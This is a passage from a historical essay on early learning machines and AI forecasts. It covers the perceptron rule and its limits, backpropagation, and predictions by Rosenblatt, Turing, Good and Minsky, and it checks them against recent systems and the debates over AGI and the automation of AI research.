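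The Mark I could also learn by error correction, changing its connections only after a wrong answer. According to the blog essay *The machine that learned too early* (2026), the Mark I distinguished squares from circles with 99.8 per cent accuracy and learned to tell the letters X and E apart without error after 20 examples. These were carefully limited tests with two possible answers.

### The learning rule

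The error-correction rule is easiest to follow in a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The unit multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds a constant b, called the bias. Its answer y is 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise:

y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

If t is the correct answer, the rule after each example is:

- wᵢ becomes wᵢ + (t − y)xᵢ
- b becomes b + (t − y)

When the unit's output is correct, t − y is zero and nothing changes. If it outputs 0 instead of 1, the rule raises the bias and the weights of the inputs that were on, and it lowers them if the unit outputs 1 instead of 0.

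Suppose the unit has to learn AND, so it should output 1 only when both inputs are 1. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the bias b start at 0, and the examples come in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. On the first pass the unit outputs 0 every time, which is wrong only for 11, so w₁, w₂ and b all rise to 1. On the second pass it wrongly outputs 1 for 00, so b falls back to 0. The table gives the values at the end of each pass.

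| Pass | Corrections | w₁ | w₂ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

With the final values, the totals for the four examples are −2, −1, 0 and 1. Only the last is above zero, so the unit has learned AND. The same rule works on real measurements. Dobson and Mosteirin apply it to the petal and sepal sizes of 100 irises, and the unit learns to separate two species in three passes.

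Rosenblatt and others proved the perceptron convergence theorem, which states that if any weights classify all the examples correctly, the rule will find such weights after a finite number of corrections. The proof compares how fast the weights move toward a solution with how fast their length grows. Suppose a solution, with its weights and bias treated as a vector of length 1, classifies every example with a margin of at least γ. Each correction moves the unit's own weights at least γ further in the direction of that solution. Because each correction follows a mistake, it adds at most R² to the square of their length, where R is the length of the longest example (counting the bias as an input that is always 1). After M corrections, the weights have therefore moved at least Mγ in the solution's direction, while their length is at most R√M. This is possible only if M is at most R²/γ². For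 AND, the limit is 51 corrections, and the run above needed ten.

The theorem's main limitation is that it applies only if a solution exists. Even then, learning can take a very long time if the margin is tiny, and the theorem does not guarantee correct answers on new examples.

### What a single unit cannot learn

Exclusive-or, or XOR, is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. To compute it, a single unit would need weights that satisfy four conditions:

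- Input 00 must give 0, so b ≤ 0.
- Input 11 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.
- Input 10 must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
- Input 01 must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0.

Adding the first two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. Adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. No values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy both, so the learning rule never stops adjusting them.

Adding one intermediate unit solves the problem. If it computes AND and passes its answer h to the final unit, the final unit can compute XOR by checking whether x₁ + x₂ − 2h is above zero. The Mark I had a layer of intermediate units, so it could have learned XOR if its random wiring happened to produce a suitable one. Rosenblatt had shown that a perceptron with enough of these association units could make any classification. But a grid of 400 photocells has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible images, a number with 121 digits, so the number of units needed could be impossibly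 large.

### Minsky and Papert

Marvin Minsky attended the Bronx High School of Science with Rosenblatt and built a small learning machine in 1951. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which examined what a perceptron could compute if each association unit was connected to only part of the image, a restriction necessary for any affordable machine. The book is often misremembered as having ended research on neural networks by proving that they could not compute XOR.

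One of Minsky and Papert's theorems was about parity, which means deciding whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even. XOR is parity with two points. They proved that to compute parity, a perceptron needs at least one association unit connected to every point in the image. A perceptron with 400 photocells would therefore need a unit with 400 connections, which defeats the purpose of combining many simple local measurements.

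They also proved that a perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece if each unit covers only a small area. The proof uses four figures, each with three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. If both links go to the same bar, the remaining bar is separate. If one link goes to the top bar and the other to the bottom, the whole figure is connected.

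With both links at the top, the figure is in two pieces, so the perceptron's total must be below the threshold. Moving only the left link down connects the figure, so it must push the total above the threshold. Moving only the right link down must do the same. No unit covers both ends, so the effects of the two moves add up, and making both must push the total higher still. The perceptron will then classify the figure as connected when it is in two pieces. This is the same contradiction as in XOR, in a form that affected real images.

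Some of their results were positive. They showed, for example, that a perceptron can recognise a convex figure with units that each check only three points. All these theorems concerned machines with one layer of adjustable weights.

Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with many trainable layers. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. They also allowed that someone might find a powerful convergence theorem for such networks, though nobody had one at the time. In a volume of reports edited by Rosenblatt (1963), the mathematician Harry Kesten was still working on the convergence of perceptrons with four layers. Minsky and Papert were right about what researchers could then prove, but wrong to guess that work on networks with more layers would be fruitless.

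### How much the book explains

The book explains only part of the fall in funding, because much of the fall came before it was published. Two other American groups, Bernard Widrow's at Stanford University and one at the nearby Stanford Research Institute, had largely turned to other work by 1969. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) discusses each group's departure separately from Rosenblatt's. Rosenblatt was spending much of his time studying whether rats could acquire a learned skill through injections of brain extract from trained rats. According to Dobson and Mosteirin, the Navy kept funding him until 1971, when he drowned in a sailing accident on his 43rd birthday.

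Funding had also been unequal from the start. The Navy spent $40,000 on the perceptron in 1958 and planned to spend $100,000 the next year. In 1963 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency gave MIT about $2.2 million for a computing programme that included Minsky's group. Olazaran argues that people came to see the book as a final refutation because symbolic AI was by then an established field and this account justified its position.

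Papert (1988) joked that the standard history gave him a part in a fairy tale about two daughters of cybernetics, one natural and one artificial. But he admitted that there had been some hostility behind the book, and that he and Minsky had thought perceptrons were wasting money and research effort. The book probably discouraged people from entering the field in the 1970s, but others had left before it was published.

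### Samuel's checkers player

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, the other famous learning machine of the 1950s, also adjusted weights. In a 1959 paper he described how it learned by playing against a copy of itself. The program scored a position directly, then searched several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. If the search gave a better result than the direct score, the program raised the weights of the features that had favoured the position. The copy kept its weights fixed until the learning player beat it, then took on the winner's weights.

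Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, such as control of the centre, and the program used 16 at a time. It replaced those that proved least useful with others from the list. It could use only features that Samuel had thought of. After 28 games of this kind, he judged that it played better than average but not as well as a master.

In July 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM presented Nealey as a former state champion, and for decades writers cited the game as proof that a machine had reached championship level. Jonathan Schaeffer, a Canadian computer scientist who later led the team behind the checkers program Chinook, found that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and had lost the 1962 game through a bad mistake. In a rematch the next year, Nealey won one game and drew the other five. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its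 games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were playing for the world title.

Samuel had shown that a program could improve through experience, but one game was little evidence of how far it had improved. The checkers program Chinook did not win the world title until 1994, and its developers had tuned its scoring mostly by hand.

### Training the layers in between

Samuel chose the features his program used, and Rosenblatt left those of the Mark I to random wiring. Neither had a good way for a machine to develop its own features. In a network, doing so requires training the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output. When the output is wrong, the training method has to identify which earlier connections contributed to the error.

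Rosenblatt tried to solve this. A chapter of *Principles of Neurodynamics* describes a "back-propagating error correction procedure", which passed estimates of error from the response units to the units behind them. But his units could only be on or off, so a small change in a weight usually had no effect and occasionally flipped a unit from off to on. This gave no indication of whether raising or lowering a weight would help. His procedure relied partly on random changes.

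The modern method, backpropagation, replaces the switch with a smooth curve s that rises gradually from 0 to 1. Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit h = s(ux) and an output y = s(vh), and measure the error as ½(y − t)². For the usual curve, whose slope at any point is s(1 − s), calculus shows how quickly the error changes with each weight:

- for v: (y − t) × y(1 − y) × h
- for u: (y − t) × y(1 − y) × v × h(1 − h) × x

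The first two factors are the same in both lines, so the computer works them out once at the output and passes the result back through v to the hidden unit. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. With more layers it repeats the backward step, so it can adjust millions of weights with little more computation than it takes to run the network forwards and back.

The American researcher Paul Werbos described how to use the method in his 1974 dissertation, but it became widely known only in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in *Nature*. It has no guarantee like that of the convergence theorem, and it can settle on weights that are not the best. But it works well enough in practice that the powerful theorem Minsky and Papert had thought might rescue deep networks proved unnecessary.

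### Data and computing power

Backpropagation took time to succeed. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes with an error rate of about 5 per cent. The network had 9,760 adjustable weights and learned from 7,291 digits. Its early layers detected simple features, such as edges, wherever they appeared in the image. In the early 1960s Rosenblatt had simulated four- and five-layer networks with built-in edge detectors, modelled on a cat's visual cortex, but LeCun's network learned its detectors from the data.

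Photographs of ordinary objects were much harder, and for two decades neural networks had no clear lead over other methods. That changed with ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had paid tens of thousands of people online to label. In its annual contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. In 2012 a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton missed the right category 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry.

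Their network, later called AlexNet, was recognisably descended from LeCun's. It used some new training techniques but differed most in size, with about 60 million weights, some 6,000 times as many as the postcode reader. It learned from 1.2 million photographs, about 165 times as many examples. Two graphics processors made for video games trained it in less than a week. The result was good evidence that earlier networks had lacked data and computing power as well as a learning method. Within three years the best entry's error was below 4 per cent.

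Neural networks have kept growing. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has nearly 7,000 times as many weights as AlexNet and about 800 million times as many as the Mark I. Based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, its training took roughly 80 million times as much computation as AlexNet's. Rosenblatt had not expected such growth. In 1958 he wrote that a perceptron could manage sophisticated tasks with "an amazingly small number of units". He also wrote that no digital computer could match the perceptron's speed and flexibility, but his successors simulated their networks on digital computers.

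### The predictions of 1958 against today's systems

Machines can now do most of what Rosenblatt listed. Language models read print and much handwriting, and phones have responded to spoken commands since the early 2010s. In 2014 Facebook's DeepFace matched photographs of faces with 97.35 per cent accuracy, close to the human score on the same test. In 2024 two Harvard students connected camera glasses to a face-search service and greeted strangers by name. Press reports in 1958 also mentioned a machine that could tell a collie from a beagle, and both breeds are categories in the ImageNet contest.

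The prediction about speech translation has largely come true. In 2025 Google added spoken translation to its video calls, and Apple added it to its earphones. Both cover a limited number of languages, and neither is quite instant, because the software often has to wait for the end of a sentence. Language models can also find and summarise scientific papers, though they still sometimes misreport findings or invent references.

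By 1965 aircraft were landing automatically with passengers on board, as Rosenblatt had predicted, but they followed radio beams and used ordinary feedback control instead of the method he expected. Since 2016, software on NASA's Curiosity rover has chosen rocks on Mars for the rover's laser to examine. In December 2025 NASA drove another rover, Perseverance, along routes that Anthropic's language model Claude had planned from images. Engineers on Earth checked the commands before sending them.

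Machines now have four of the six abilities predicted in the *Times*'s opening sentence. They can talk, see, write and walk, though robots do not always walk reliably. Only six of 21 humanoid robots finished a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025. No robot can build a complete copy of itself without people. Whether a machine could be conscious remains unsettled, because researchers have no agreed test. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with several scientific theories of consciousness and found that none of the systems was a strong candidate for being conscious.

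The claim that a machine would learn "without any human training or control" was half right. A language model gets most of its knowledge from text that nobody has to label. But people choose the text, and developers then train the model further on human judgments of its answers.

Rosenblatt gave a firmer deadline in June 1963, when he told a reporter that a machine able to perform "all the functions of an office secretary and receptionist" would be possible within five years, by 1968. Current systems can answer calls, arrange meetings and write letters, but no single machine does the whole job, which includes dealing with visitors and parcels. The delay factor is already 12.6. He also predicted that machines would soon hold a conversation and, at the mention of Polonius, discuss *Hamlet*. Chatbots can do that easily, but the public could not try one that did it well until OpenAI released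 ChatGPT in November 2022, 59 years after his prediction.

### The right method and the wrong date

Rosenblatt's central idea, that a machine could learn by adjusting the connections in a network, is now the basis of nearly all leading AI systems. AlexNet came 54 years after the demonstration in Suitland. In the 1970s many researchers regarded him as a showman, and one told the historian Pamela McCorduck that he had been "a press agent's dream". That judgment now looks unfair to his research.

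A simulation that could tell left from right was not good evidence for Rosenblatt's forecast that machines would soon translate speech. The later success of neural networks depended on backpropagation, millions of labelled images and computers far more powerful than any available in 1958. Rosenblatt recognised some of what was missing. He wrote that his theory was "still in its infancy" and that the cost of an association unit would have to fall to a few hundredths of what it was. But he greatly underestimated the scale of what was needed, and in 1963 he was still promising a mechanical secretary in five years.

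Simon could claim success in 1998 only by ignoring his ten-year deadline, and Rosenblatt must also be held to any dates he gave. Rosenblatt's 1958 predictions fare better than Simon's because he gave few dates and often wrote "in principle" or "possible". He also deserves more credit than Simon for his choice of method, since the programs that eventually translated speech and recognised faces worked by learning.

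Rosenblatt might have objected to using these machines to judge his work. By 1961 he insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model" and that inventing devices for artificial intelligence was not his main purpose. The success of neural networks does not show that he was right about the brain. Neuroscientists have found no clear evidence that the brain trains itself by backpropagation, and a person learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs.

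## Forecasts of human-level machines, from Turing to Minsky

Simon forecast a chess champion and Rosenblatt a mechanical secretary, but several of their contemporaries forecast human-level AI, a machine that could do roughly all the intellectual work people do. They rarely defined it in quite the same way, so a predicted date means little without the forecaster's definition.

### Turing's two dates

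Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight, and must decide which is which. The person tries to help the interrogator, while the computer may lie. In one of Turing's sample answers, the player takes about 30 seconds to add two numbers and gives a total 100 too low.

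Turing expected that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would identify them correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time. The computer therefore had to fool the interrogator in at least three games out of ten, compared with the five expected if the interrogator simply guessed.

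The storage Turing specified, measured in what we now call bits, comes to 125 megabytes, about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day himself, and calculated that sixty people could fill such a store in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He based his forecast on these estimates of memory and labour in 1950, when no program could hold a conversation. He also suggested a shortcut of programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it.

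Turing was almost exactly right about the hardware, since an ordinary personal computer of 2000 had roughly that much memory. But the programs entered in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on his game, were still easy to detect.

Turing gave a much later date in January 1952, in a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. When Newman said it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred", Turing agreed and said at least 100 years. The Turing archive in Cambridge holds the script, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952).

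The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, uses this answer to argue that it is a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. She is right about the unrestricted test, which Turing did not expect a machine to pass until 2052 at the earliest. But his 1950 paper does contain a fifty-year forecast for a five-minute test with an average interrogator, and that forecast can be checked.

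Many writers have taken the game as a definition of thinking. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy did so in 1956, when they objected that a machine could in principle pass without thinking, by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation. Jack Copeland, introducing a reprint of Turing's paper, answers that Turing offered a practical criterion, not a definition. The lookup table is impractical. If an interrogator types 300 characters from a set of 30 symbols, it needs about 10⁴⁴³ entries, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Copeland adds, as Turing acknowledged, that a machine might think so differently from a human that it failed the game, so on this view failing is not evidence against thinking, although passing is evidence for it.

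In the same paragraph of 1950, Turing also wrote that he believed people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted" by the end of the century. That had not happened by 2000, and the claim that machines think is still disputed today.

### Good's moving dates

I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, gave four dates in eleven years. Muehlhauser collected them from the original publications.

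| Year | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" | about 1979 (1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | a machine that designs a better one, and an explosive development in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | an "ultraintelligent machine" | more probably than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | an ultraintelligent machine | about 1994 (1984 to 2004) |

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good gave his twenty-year estimate a margin of a factor of one and a half either way. He also made it conditional on someone building the machine within a century, which he thought more likely than not. His 1965 statement is compatible with the earlier guesses, because a machine built in 1978 would also have arrived before 2000. He clearly retreated in 1970, when his expected date was sixteen years later than the one he had given in 1962.

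Good (1962) argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and the baby Isaac Newton for a little more. They would then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He put the cost at between $50 million and $5 billion. He admitted that programs had not yet produced much original thought, but he believed that better computers and programming methods were speeding up the work. However, he could not point to a machine with a lizard's intelligence, and nothing in the programs of 1962 showed how long it would take to build one.

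### The intelligence explosion

Good's argument has lasted better than the predicted dates. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

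Cyberneticians were already discussing similar ideas. A forum comment, *A passage from McCulloch (1952) that nearly suggests Good's intelligence explosion*, quotes Warren McCulloch on a machine that gathers parts, assembles a copy of itself and, because it can learn, makes other machines better adapted to their surroundings. McCulloch did not add that the process would speed up.

B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer, argued on television in 1962 that a machine as intelligent as a man would be pointless, since people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that if someone could build such a machine, doubling the budget would probably make it ultraintelligent. He offered no evidence for this, but his argument needs some such claim, because a machine only as good as its designers would add just one more designer to the team.

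The argument also leaves out how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose a machine takes 12 months to design a successor that works twice as fast. If the next design needs the same amount of work, it takes six months, the one after takes three, and the endless series fits into two years. If each design needs twice as much work as the last, every one takes 12 months and progress is steady. If each needs three times as much, the intervals lengthen to 18 months and then 27. Yudkowsky, in a later analysis, treats this as a question of how fast intelligence grows when it is reinvested. Good's argument shows that a machine could improve its successors, but it doesn't establish which of these cases applies.

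He predicted the machine's design better than its date. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a vast artificial neural network that learned by positive and negative reinforcement, and he thought teaching it would be like teaching a child. It would have to handle ordinary language well so that it and its teacher could instruct each other quickly. His hardware forecast was again too early. He wrote that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, but the Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million. Personal computers passed a billion in 2000.

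### Minsky, and a quotation he denied

Marvin Minsky, then 33, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". The word "may" makes this a statement of possibility more than a forecast. When he died in January 2016, two months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, machines surpassed people at several games and a few other tasks, but not in general intelligence.

Minsky went further in a 1967 textbook. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and the forecast failed. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at the end of that period, but no program could yet hold a sensible conversation or reliably recognise everyday objects in photographs.

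Minsky was confident partly because he believed slow hardware was not the main obstacle. At a panel discussion in 1961 he said an IBM 704 with more memory could still possibly be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. He was also willing to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read print faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait to collect. Pierce later chaired the committee that wrote the ALPAC report on machine translation.

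Minsky probably did not make the best-known forecast attributed to him. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years, or between 1973 and 1978. According to the quotation, the machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and a few months later it would be a genius.

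Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal at the time, according to Pamela McCorduck's history of the field. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". There are other reasons to doubt the article. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit, so Darrach never saw the demonstrations he described.

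Minsky's account of what he did believe is hard to confirm. He recalled agreeing with McCarthy that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, or of McCarthy giving a similar one before 1977. Minsky made a bold forecast in his 1967 textbook, which makes the quotation plausible but doesn't prove it genuine. The textbook is safer evidence of what he predicted.

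### The cautious forecasters

Shannon had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, and a colleague who ranked computer scientists by their faith in thinking machines put him "a little left of center", towards the believers. In 1961 he said that a large enough computer could in principle imitate the brain, but only if someone first described the brain in full detail, which nobody could do. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would need a different kind of computer, in which groups of components performed functions that no single component did. Artificial neural networks have this property, although they run on conventional digital hardware.

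Two years later Shannon wrote that heuristic programming would make remarkable advances in ten or twenty years. He expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets in that time, because they had a few thousand neurons at best, while he estimated that the brain had some ten billion. He thought the problem of machines outsmarting people and taking over was "a long way in the future" and might never arise. He gave no date for such machines, so he took less risk than Good or Minsky. But he named the right difficulties, and his forecast for neural networks held for well over two decades.

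The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to work closely together long before machines worked alone. His 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis" cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". In 1962 he took charge of the Pentagon office that paid for much of the era's interactive computing, including the MIT programme that supported Minsky's group. Most office work now relies on the partnership he described, which has lasted far longer than fifteen years.

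The earliest survey of the field that Muehlhauser found dates from 1972, and Donald Michie published its results in 1973. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in machine intelligence or close to it, when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level:

- 27 per cent said within 20 years, or by 1992.
- 32 per cent said in 20 to 50 years, or by 2022.
- 42 per cent said in more than 50 years.

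The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. More than two in five of these scientists expected human-level machines no sooner than 2022, so quoting only Minsky and Good misrepresents expert opinion. The most pessimistic group was right, unless some system before late 2022 counts as human-level. The survey did not record how sure anyone was, and because it followed a decade of disappointments, a poll in 1960 might have produced quite different results.

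### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, whether AI deserved its grants. The council published his report in 1973 with several replies. Lighthill thought two kinds of work had a future: automating particular tasks and using computers to study the brain. Both had achieved something, though less than their supporters had promised. He saw little value in the general-purpose robot research that was supposed to connect them.

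Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. Programs succeeded in small artificial worlds, such as a table with a few coloured blocks, but their methods broke down as the number of objects and facts grew. He also examined the field's forecasts. Scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He advised readers to compare such claims with how the predictions of the 1950s had turned out.

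The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that the work Lighthill dismissed was the subject's basic research, which might well take longer to produce results. In a televised debate at the Royal Institution in London, Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory argued against Lighthill. McCarthy wrote in a review that AI studies problem-solving in its own right, whether a brain or a factory does it, and that researchers had always known about the combinatorial explosion. But he conceded that too much AI work had the "Look Ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do something new and publishes without explaining what anyone can learn from it.

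According to a leading textbook that Muehlhauser cites, the British government used Lighthill's report to end support for AI research at all but two universities. It restored funding in the 1980s through the Alvey programme. American military funding also fell in the early 1970s, but this had little to do with Lighthill, because Congress had already told the Pentagon to favour research with a direct military use. But the computer scientist Nils Nilsson remembered 1975 to 1985 as boom years for the field, and a student who visited MIT's laboratory in 1974 found it growing explosively.

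Lighthill was right about the 1980s and 2000. His advice on what to fund has held up less well, because the most capable systems of the 2020s came from general methods that work on language, images and robot control. Like Dreyfus, he had good evidence that existing methods would not scale, but he treated it as evidence against the whole project.

### The Turing test in 2025

A program first matched the figures in Turing's forecast in June 2014, when the chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges at a London event that it was human in five-minute conversations. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its bad English and ignorance. An IEEE Spectrum article says that it did not pass the Turing test, despite the publicity, but notes that Turing allowed a computer "all sorts of tricks" and that posing as a foreigner would be one of them.

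Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, provided better evidence in March 2025. They recruited 126 students and 158 members of the public, who played 1,023 games. In each game an interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a computer at the same time, on a split screen, and then decided which one was the human. Jones and Bergen told some of the language models simply to convince the interrogator that they were human, and others to act as a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

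| System | Interrogators who took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% |

Turing's forecast required only a 30 per cent success rate, which four of the six systems reached. The delay factor is 1.5, or about 1.3 for anyone who accepts Goostman's result, which is very good by the standards of this period. His estimate of the program's size was much less accurate. At 6.5 trillion bits, Llama 3.1 is about 6,500 times as large as the store he thought sufficient, although nobody has shown that a smaller program could not reach 30 per cent.

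ELIZA's result shows how low the threshold is. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the program at MIT in the 1960s to turn a user's statements back into questions, and it still fooled nearly a quarter of interrogators. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human more often than the real people it played against, who were chosen only 27 per cent of the time. Since a machine cannot be more human than a person, the interrogators must have been judging by a stereotype of how people type. Most of them made small talk, which does not test much reasoning.

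Critics had predicted this weakness. Hector Levesque proposed his pairs of trophy-and-suitcase questions partly because he thought the Turing test rewarded deception and evasive chat. A longer test with expert interrogators would answer some of the criticism. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass such a test by 2029. The bet, which is still open, calls for three judges who each interview every candidate for two hours. This format is closer than the San Diego study's to the test with no questions barred.

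### Whether any system is human-level

Few researchers now use Turing's game to decide whether AI has reached the human level. They argue instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), for which they have no agreed definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above the human level in a wide range of fields. Surveys of experts often ask about machines that outperform people at every task, which is a stricter standard. Sarma and colleagues find that definitions account for only part of the disagreement. People with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

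The dispute intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The model was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The best model in March had scored about half a per cent. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with supporting software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context, and 62.7 per cent with the standard software that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, uses to compare models. The foundation said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The Spanish newspaper *Expansión* announced in a headline that AGI had arrived, while Gary Marcus disputed that Astra qualified.

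The two scores reflect a disagreement about what to count. People also use notes and tools, so it seems fair to judge a model together with its software. But a person can face a new kind of puzzle without an engineer first adapting those notes and tools. Neither score is much evidence of how a model would do in ordinary jobs, where goals are vague and mistakes may not show for months.

Whether the predicted machines now exist depends on the definition. Language models have met Turing's five-minute standard. It is disputed whether they have reached the adult human level used in the 1972 survey. No system meets Good's definition, which requires a machine to far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. All four dates he predicted for such a machine have passed, including 2004, the end of the range he gave in 1970.

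### AI's share of AI research

The process Good described could begin before any machine meets his definition, if AI systems do a growing share of the work of building AI. Sarma and colleagues call this the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if machines substantially automate more than half of AI research. Language models drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' report, with people directing and checking the work.

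Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

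Both companies have commercial reasons to report fast progress, and there is less outside evidence. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results.

Automating even a large share of research need not produce an intelligence explosion. If machines did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, a project would take 74 per cent as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, with the remaining human work setting the limit. Experiments also need computing time, and cleverer researchers would still need it even if they used it better.

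Measurements of AI progress do not yet show the intelligence explosion Good predicted. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, rose by about 16 points a year between August 2025 and September 2026, close to the 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. This is weak evidence against Good's prediction, because most of the rise in Claude's reported share came in the last six months, and models built with Claude's help may not have appeared yet.

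## Machines that can do any work, and the end of jobs, 1960 to 1966

Herbert Simon made one of the most quoted forecasts of the period in an essay about company management, where he wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he explained which jobs he expected people to keep, although the sentence on its own seems to predict human-level AI and the end of employment by 1980.

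### Simon's sentence in its passage

Simon's essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" first appeared in a 1960 collection edited by Melvin Anshen and George Bach. *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, a paper on computers and jobs, cites that edition. Simon reprinted the essay in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), and later writers have often dated the forecast from the reprint. The website AGIRecord, for example, dates the prediction to 1965 and its deadline to 1985, but the correct years are 1960 and 1980.

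Quotations also tend to drop the first word of Simon's sentence, "Technologically", which contrasts with "Economically" at the start of his next sentence. He was separating what machines could do from what companies would find it worthwhile to use them for. RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) similarly argues that once programmers had solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on whether the computer could do the task than on economic and other consequences.

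Simon expected people to keep work in rough physical surroundings, including some manual jobs and operating earth-moving equipment. They would also keep some problems with no set procedure and some services that depended on face-to-face contact. Within companies, he thought people would do somewhat less of the day-to-day work and somewhat more maintenance of the system that did it.

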